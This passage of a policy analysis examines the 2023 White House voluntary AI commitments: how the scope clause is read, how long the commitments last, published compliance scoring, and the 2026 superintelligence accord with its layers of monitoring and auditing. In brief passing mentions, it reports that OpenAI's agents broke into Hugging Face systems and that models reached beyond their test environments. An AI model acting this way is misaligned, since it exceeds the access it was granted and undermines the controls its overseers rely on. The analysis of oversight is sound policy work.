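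The moving reading has a serious practical weakness, because it would make a company's duties depend on a rival's release schedule and on differences between models too small to measure reliably. A developer that was always a close second could release strong models for years without having to red-team or publicly report on any of them. This weakness, along with the text's use of named models, makes the fixed reading the better one for the July text, though a company could still reasonably argue for the moving reading.

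### The September clause

In September 2023 the White House dropped the examples and changed the threshold from the industry frontier to the "current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

The new comparison suited the eight companies that joined in September. Fist had observed in July that the first seven companies included most of those with the expertise and computing power to build frontier systems. A company in the second group that was well behind GPT-4 could have accepted the July text and then gone years without a model in scope. The September text applies to such a company as soon as it improves on its own best model.

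On the same reading of "current", the September bar is almost never higher than the July bar, because a company's best released model can't be better than the industry's best. For the industry leader the two bars are the same. The gaps come from other changes in the wording:

- Without named models, the main evidence for the fixed reading disappears. If the bar moves, a leading company's smaller models escape, even when they are stronger than anything its competitors sell.
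- The July parenthesis compares new models with "released" ones, but the September clause refers to the best model a company has "produced". A company that keeps a stronger model for internal use could therefore release a weaker one to the public and treat it as exempt.
- The special rule for images is gone as well. A company whose best model is a chatbot could argue that its new image generator is not more powerful overall and needs no watermark.

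The last gap matters little for a company whose main models are image generators, since it would be comparing one image generator with another. The clause gives no baseline for a company that has never produced a generative model, and that company's first model is presumably covered.

There is no good evidence that the first seven companies moved to the September clause. In its September fact sheet, the White House wrote that the new commitments built on those of July and listed only the eight new companies as making them. Wang and colleagues wrote that the White House "modified the scope of the commitments" that month, which might suggest an amendment for everyone, but they did not report that any of the original companies had agreed to one. OpenAI still had the July clause, with GPT-4 and the other examples, on its website in November 2025. Unless a company has adopted the later wording,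 it is fair to assume that it is bound by the version it accepted.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose we could score every model's overall power on a single scale, though neither version of the document contains one. When a company joins, the industry's best model scores 50 and the company's own best scores 40. Some years later those scores have risen to 90 and 70, and the company releases three new models that score 80, 60 and 45.

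| Clause and reading | Score to beat | Model scoring 80 | Model scoring 60 | Model scoring 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, fixed at signing | 50 | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| July, moving | 90 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| September, fixed at signing | 40 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| September, moving | 70 | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |

In this case, how "current" is read matters more than which version applies. Switching from the fixed to the moving reading removes two models from either clause, while switching from the July to the September version adds only one. The second row is the most troubling, since the model that scores 80 is the most powerful the company has ever built, yet the company is not committed to a testing regime for it because a competitor has built a more powerful one.

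### The fixed reading in 2026

If the fixed reading is right, the July clause now excludes very little. Some small, cheap models outperform the original GPT-4, as the Epoch AI scores below show. All four newer models come from companies that accepted the July text.

| Model | Released | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 126.0 | 121.5–134.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | March 2025 | 131.1 | 127.5–136.6 |
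| GPT-4.1 nano (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 130.9 | 127.7–136.2 |
| GPT-5 nano (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 141.0 | 137.1–147.5 |
| GPT-5.4 nano (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 146.2 | 142.7–153.8 |

The ranges for Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4.1 nano overlap with GPT-4's, so their lead is uncertain, but the two later nano models are clearly ahead. GPT-5.4 nano leads GPT-4 by about 20 points, more than twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It is clearly in scope on the fixed reading but exempt on the moving reading, because OpenAI had released the full GPT-5.4, which scores 156.1, less than two weeks earlier.

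The White House's reference to "GPT-4" is imprecise because it doesn't specify a version. The June 2023 version scores 121.8, about four points below the March version, and Google's Gemma 2 27B falls between them at 122.5. However, the requirement to surpass "any" released model suggests that the stronger version counts.

Some of the models in question run on a home computer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which anyone can download, fits on one gaming graphics card. In the Epoch AI comparison, it beat the June 2023 GPT-4 on both GPQA Diamond (62% to 31%) and LMArena (1,330 to 1,275). On the fixed reading, item 3 would have required OpenAI to guard the model's weights until it published them. Items 1 and 6 would also apply if the release was "major" and "significant".

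GPT-4 did not become less capable when better models arrived, and a model that could help someone write malicious software in 2023 can still do so. This is a reason to apply rules for the frontier even to a model that runs on a gaming graphics card, though some will find that absurd. The stronger objection is that a company that releases many small models would have to test and report on all of them. The fixed reading leaves some room to deal with this, because companies can still treat minor releases as neither "major" nor "significant", and item 1 lets them design a lighter testing regime for a small model than for a flagship.

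## How long the commitments last and how anyone could check them

The commitments have no end date. According to the preamble, companies "intend" them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Neither version gives any other guidance on duration, so each company has to decide for itself when its commitments have ended.

"Intend" is weaker than the "commit" and "will" used in the numbered items. A company that meant to keep its promises in 2023 but dropped them in 2026 would not have misstated its intentions, but it couldn't claim that the promises had expired unless the regulations had taken effect. The document includes no procedure for withdrawing, such as public notice.

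The commitments also don't specify whose regulations count. The July principles page separates the White House's plans for US legislation from its plans for an international code, which suggests that the White House meant US federal regulations. The September text doesn't include that page.

The phrase "substantially the same issues" is also loose because it refers to issues rather than duties, so a weak law could in theory replace a stronger promise on the same subject. It is unclear whether one commitment can lapse alone. The sentence covers the commitments as a group, which suggests that they all end together. But no regulator is likely to order companies to work on society's greatest challenges (item 8), so on that reading the commitments might never end. Letting each item lapse when a law covers its subject is more practical, although each company would then decide for itself whether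 a law had ended its commitment.

### Three laws that might have ended them

Three later measures overlap with the commitments enough to test the clause.

| Measure | In effect | Closest items | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order on AI | October 2023 to January 2025 | 1, 2 and 3 | Bounties, public reports |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | 1, 3 and part of 6 | Bounties, public safety reports |
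| California's frontier AI transparency law | Since January 2026 | 1, 3 and 6 | Bounties, content marking, bias |

The executive order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, their red-team results and how they protected model weights. It asked agencies for guidance on labelling AI content but did not make companies label anything. The best evidence that the order left the commitments in place is that the White House welcomed Apple as the sixteenth company to join them in July 2024, nine months after Biden signed the order.

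President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Wang and colleagues wrote that the commitments "were not undone" with it. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump "eliminated" the Biden administration's AI policies on returning to office. But a president can't cancel a company's promise, and the duration clause depends on regulations, not on who is in office. The drafters also didn't say whether repealing the order would restore any commitments it might have ended.

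The EU AI Act is a stronger candidate for ending the commitments because it is binding law. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must test them adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The date on which it would have ended the commitments is arguable, since the act entered into force in August 2024 but these duties applied only a year later. The larger objection is that the act protects people in the EU, so if it ended the commitments, a company could release a model only in the United States and have no obligation to run the tests in item 1.

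California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act comes closest to the commitments in content. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights, and a report with each new frontier model. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law covers fewer societal risks than the commitments because it focuses on catastrophes and has no rule on bias.

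The California law's future is uncertain. The White House also lists a December 2025 executive order aimed at "varying State laws" on AI, but an order can't repeal a state statute, and plaintiffs were still relying on the law in September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action over the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs cite the law to argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company.

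None of the three covers all eight items, and only the executive order was federal. If the items can lapse only together, or if only federal rules can replace them, all eight are still in effect. If each item can lapse separately and state law can replace it, a large developer could argue that California law has replaced items 3 and 6, and perhaps item 1. That argument would be much weaker for items 4 and 7. A federal law could settle the matter, but none is close to passing. Duball reported that Trump opposed one and that Congress was at an impasse.

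### No penalty and nobody to check

The text includes no penalty for breaking a commitment, no monitor, no deadlines and no request for progress reports. The July principles page describes the companies as making the commitments "immediately", which means the promises begin at once but doesn't set a date by which a company must have a watermark or a bug bounty in place.

The White House wrote on the same page that managing the risks of AI "will require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement", which amounts to admitting that the commitments supplied none of them. The preamble calls the commitments "consistent with existing laws", so they don't shield a company from liability under other rules. The plaintiffs in the Hugging Face case, for example, are suing under a California computer-crime statute, and their claim doesn't depend on the commitments.

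The missing progress report matters most to outsiders. Apart from the model reports under item 6, the companies did not promise to show that they had kept their commitments. If a company says nothing about its insider-threat programme, outsiders can't tell whether it has an excellent one or none at all.

### An attempt to check

Wang and colleagues tried to check the commitments by scoring all 16 companies on each of their 30 indicators, for a total of 480 judgments. They counted only information that a company had deliberately disclosed by December 31, 2024, which excluded leaks and press reports. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship model.

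Two of the researchers scored every pair independently, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The researchers call the 75.6% rate "substantial agreement", but that is generous for yes-or-no questions, on which two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. Ambiguous wording was a core source of the disputes. If two people who studied the commitments closely disagreed this often, companies are unlikely to read them alike.

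The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The first seven companies averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for everyone else. Part of that last gap comes from the rubric, because membership was enough to earn two of the 30 points. Those two points account for less than seven of the 33 percentage points, so most of the gap has another cause.

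These scores measure public evidence, not compliance. Adobe, for example, had disclosed that it red-teamed its image generator Firefly internally, but it received no credit because it was unclear which risks the testers had covered. A zero can mean that a company did nothing, did the work in private, or described it too vaguely. The scores also do not show that a promise changed anyone's behaviour. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they have strong commercial reasons to do that anyway.

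The scores are also nearly two years out of date, so they don't show current standings. Even at the time, they put Apple at a disadvantage because it had joined only five months before the cutoff.

### Where the rubric and the text part ways

Companies sometimes had to do more than they promised to earn full marks. The clearest case is item 4, which lets a company choose between new bounties and an existing bug bounty programme. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator. Adobe added Firefly to its existing programme, as the text allows, and scored 50%. Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta also scored 50% for doing one of the two. If either option earned full marks, the average for item 4 would rise from 34% to 50%.

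Item 2 has a similar problem. The rubric treats sharing information about risks as a duty, although it is only an option for a forum, and nine companies lost a point over it. Removing that indicator would raise the item's average only from 53% to 56%. But a strict reading that counts only joining a forum would give every company 100%, because all 16 belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium.

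One argument for the stricter rubric is that a forum that shares nothing would defeat the purpose of item 2. Wang and colleagues wrote that their criteria reflect their interpretation of the goals behind the commitments. Those criteria are a reasonable way to judge whether a company is acting responsibly, but a company could fall short of them without breaking its word.

The choice of flagship models raises the same difficulty. The rubric includes no check on whether each flagship was powerful enough to fall under the scope clause, so a company could lose points over a model that the clause exempted.

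Elsewhere the rubric gives too much credit. Content marking (item 5) has by far the highest average, 92%, and 14 companies received full marks. Half of the 16 companies got full marks by default because they did not develop audio or visual models. Anthropic received all four points for the item this way. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was about 84%, still higher than for any other commitment. Apple scored zero, Stability AI scored 75%, and the other six scored 100%. Those six all sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops a shared standard for provenance data, so the strong result may be due as much to an existing industry project as to the White House.

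The paper gives two figures for the lowest score, which is for protecting model weights (item 3). Companies average 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which is listed among 11 companies with a score of zero but has 100% in the score tables. With Palantir at zero, the average is 16.7%, and with Palantir at 100% it is 22.9%. The text of the results also states that no company received full marks, which contradicts the higher figure. Palantir may have received default points at some stage, since it mainly builds products on other companies' models, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Item 3 comes last with either figure, but the lower one is safer to quote.

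That result doesn't mean that most companies leave their weights unprotected. Silence is easier to justify on security than on any other subject, and Wang and colleagues accept that full disclosure could help thieves. They also note that each of the three indicators had been met publicly by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without harm.

### What the researchers would change

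Wang and colleagues made three recommendations for future commitments:

- **Precision:** state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it.
- **Targeting:** tailor each promise to a particular company or to its role in the supply chain.
- **Public verification:** require companies to account for what they did, for example in a transparency report six months after signing.

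The White House had already tried varying commitments by company. In its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, Meta and Microsoft took on different obligations that reflected the platforms they run.

The third recommendation would have been the easiest to add in 2023, because it needs no agreement on how to test a model. Anthropic later showed it was feasible by publishing a page that lists its commitments and matches them to its actions. But without precise wording, a company that reports on itself can decide for itself what counts as success. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for the bug bounty that Wang and colleagues had rejected. The third recommendation therefore depends heavily on the first.

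### The September 2026 accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made new voluntary commitments at the White House on September 29, 2026. All except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments. The companies did not sign the 2023 commitments, but they did sign the new agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It consists of a page of text and a page of signatures, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

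The accord has four layers. The first is internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. The second is an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment. The fourth is an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

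This goes further than the 2023 text in several ways. The new controls start during training, whereas item 1 concerns major public releases. Companies must also ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, a provision that followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had reached beyond their test environments. No 2023 commitment requires a company to contain a model while testing it. The accord also requires companies to fix problems, which item 4 does not. But the four layers have no equivalent of the 2023 promises to mark AI-generated content or publish reports on new models.

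| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | None | None |
| Monitor | None | External auditor and board committee at each company |
| Deadlines | None | Set separately in December 2026 |
| Reporting on progress | None required | To the board committee |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Trump also planned to name someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

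Two months later, on December 3, 2026, the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on dates for four central goals of what Semafor called the "nonbinding accord" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire external auditors by December 31, and the dates for control standards and board reviews are in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Outsiders will therefore soon be able to check whether each company has an auditor, whereas no one could check most of the 2023 promises.

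The accord does not trigger the duration clause. Mascellino wrote that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and a voluntary pact isn't a regulation in any ordinary sense. The signatories themselves said that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." For the five companies that signed both, the accord is best treated as an addition to their 2023 commitments. Neither Mascellino nor Rugaber and colleagues mentioned those commitments by name, although Rugaber and colleagues reported that companies had previously committed to some of the same steps.

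The four layers leave open details that will affect whether auditors make the new promises more credible. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board, and no company promises to publish the findings. If an audit finds a serious problem, the board must ensure that the company fixes it, but the public may never learn of it. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Publishing a summary of each audit would be a smaller step, and it would give outsiders the evidence that Wang and colleagues had to search for in hundreds of company documents.
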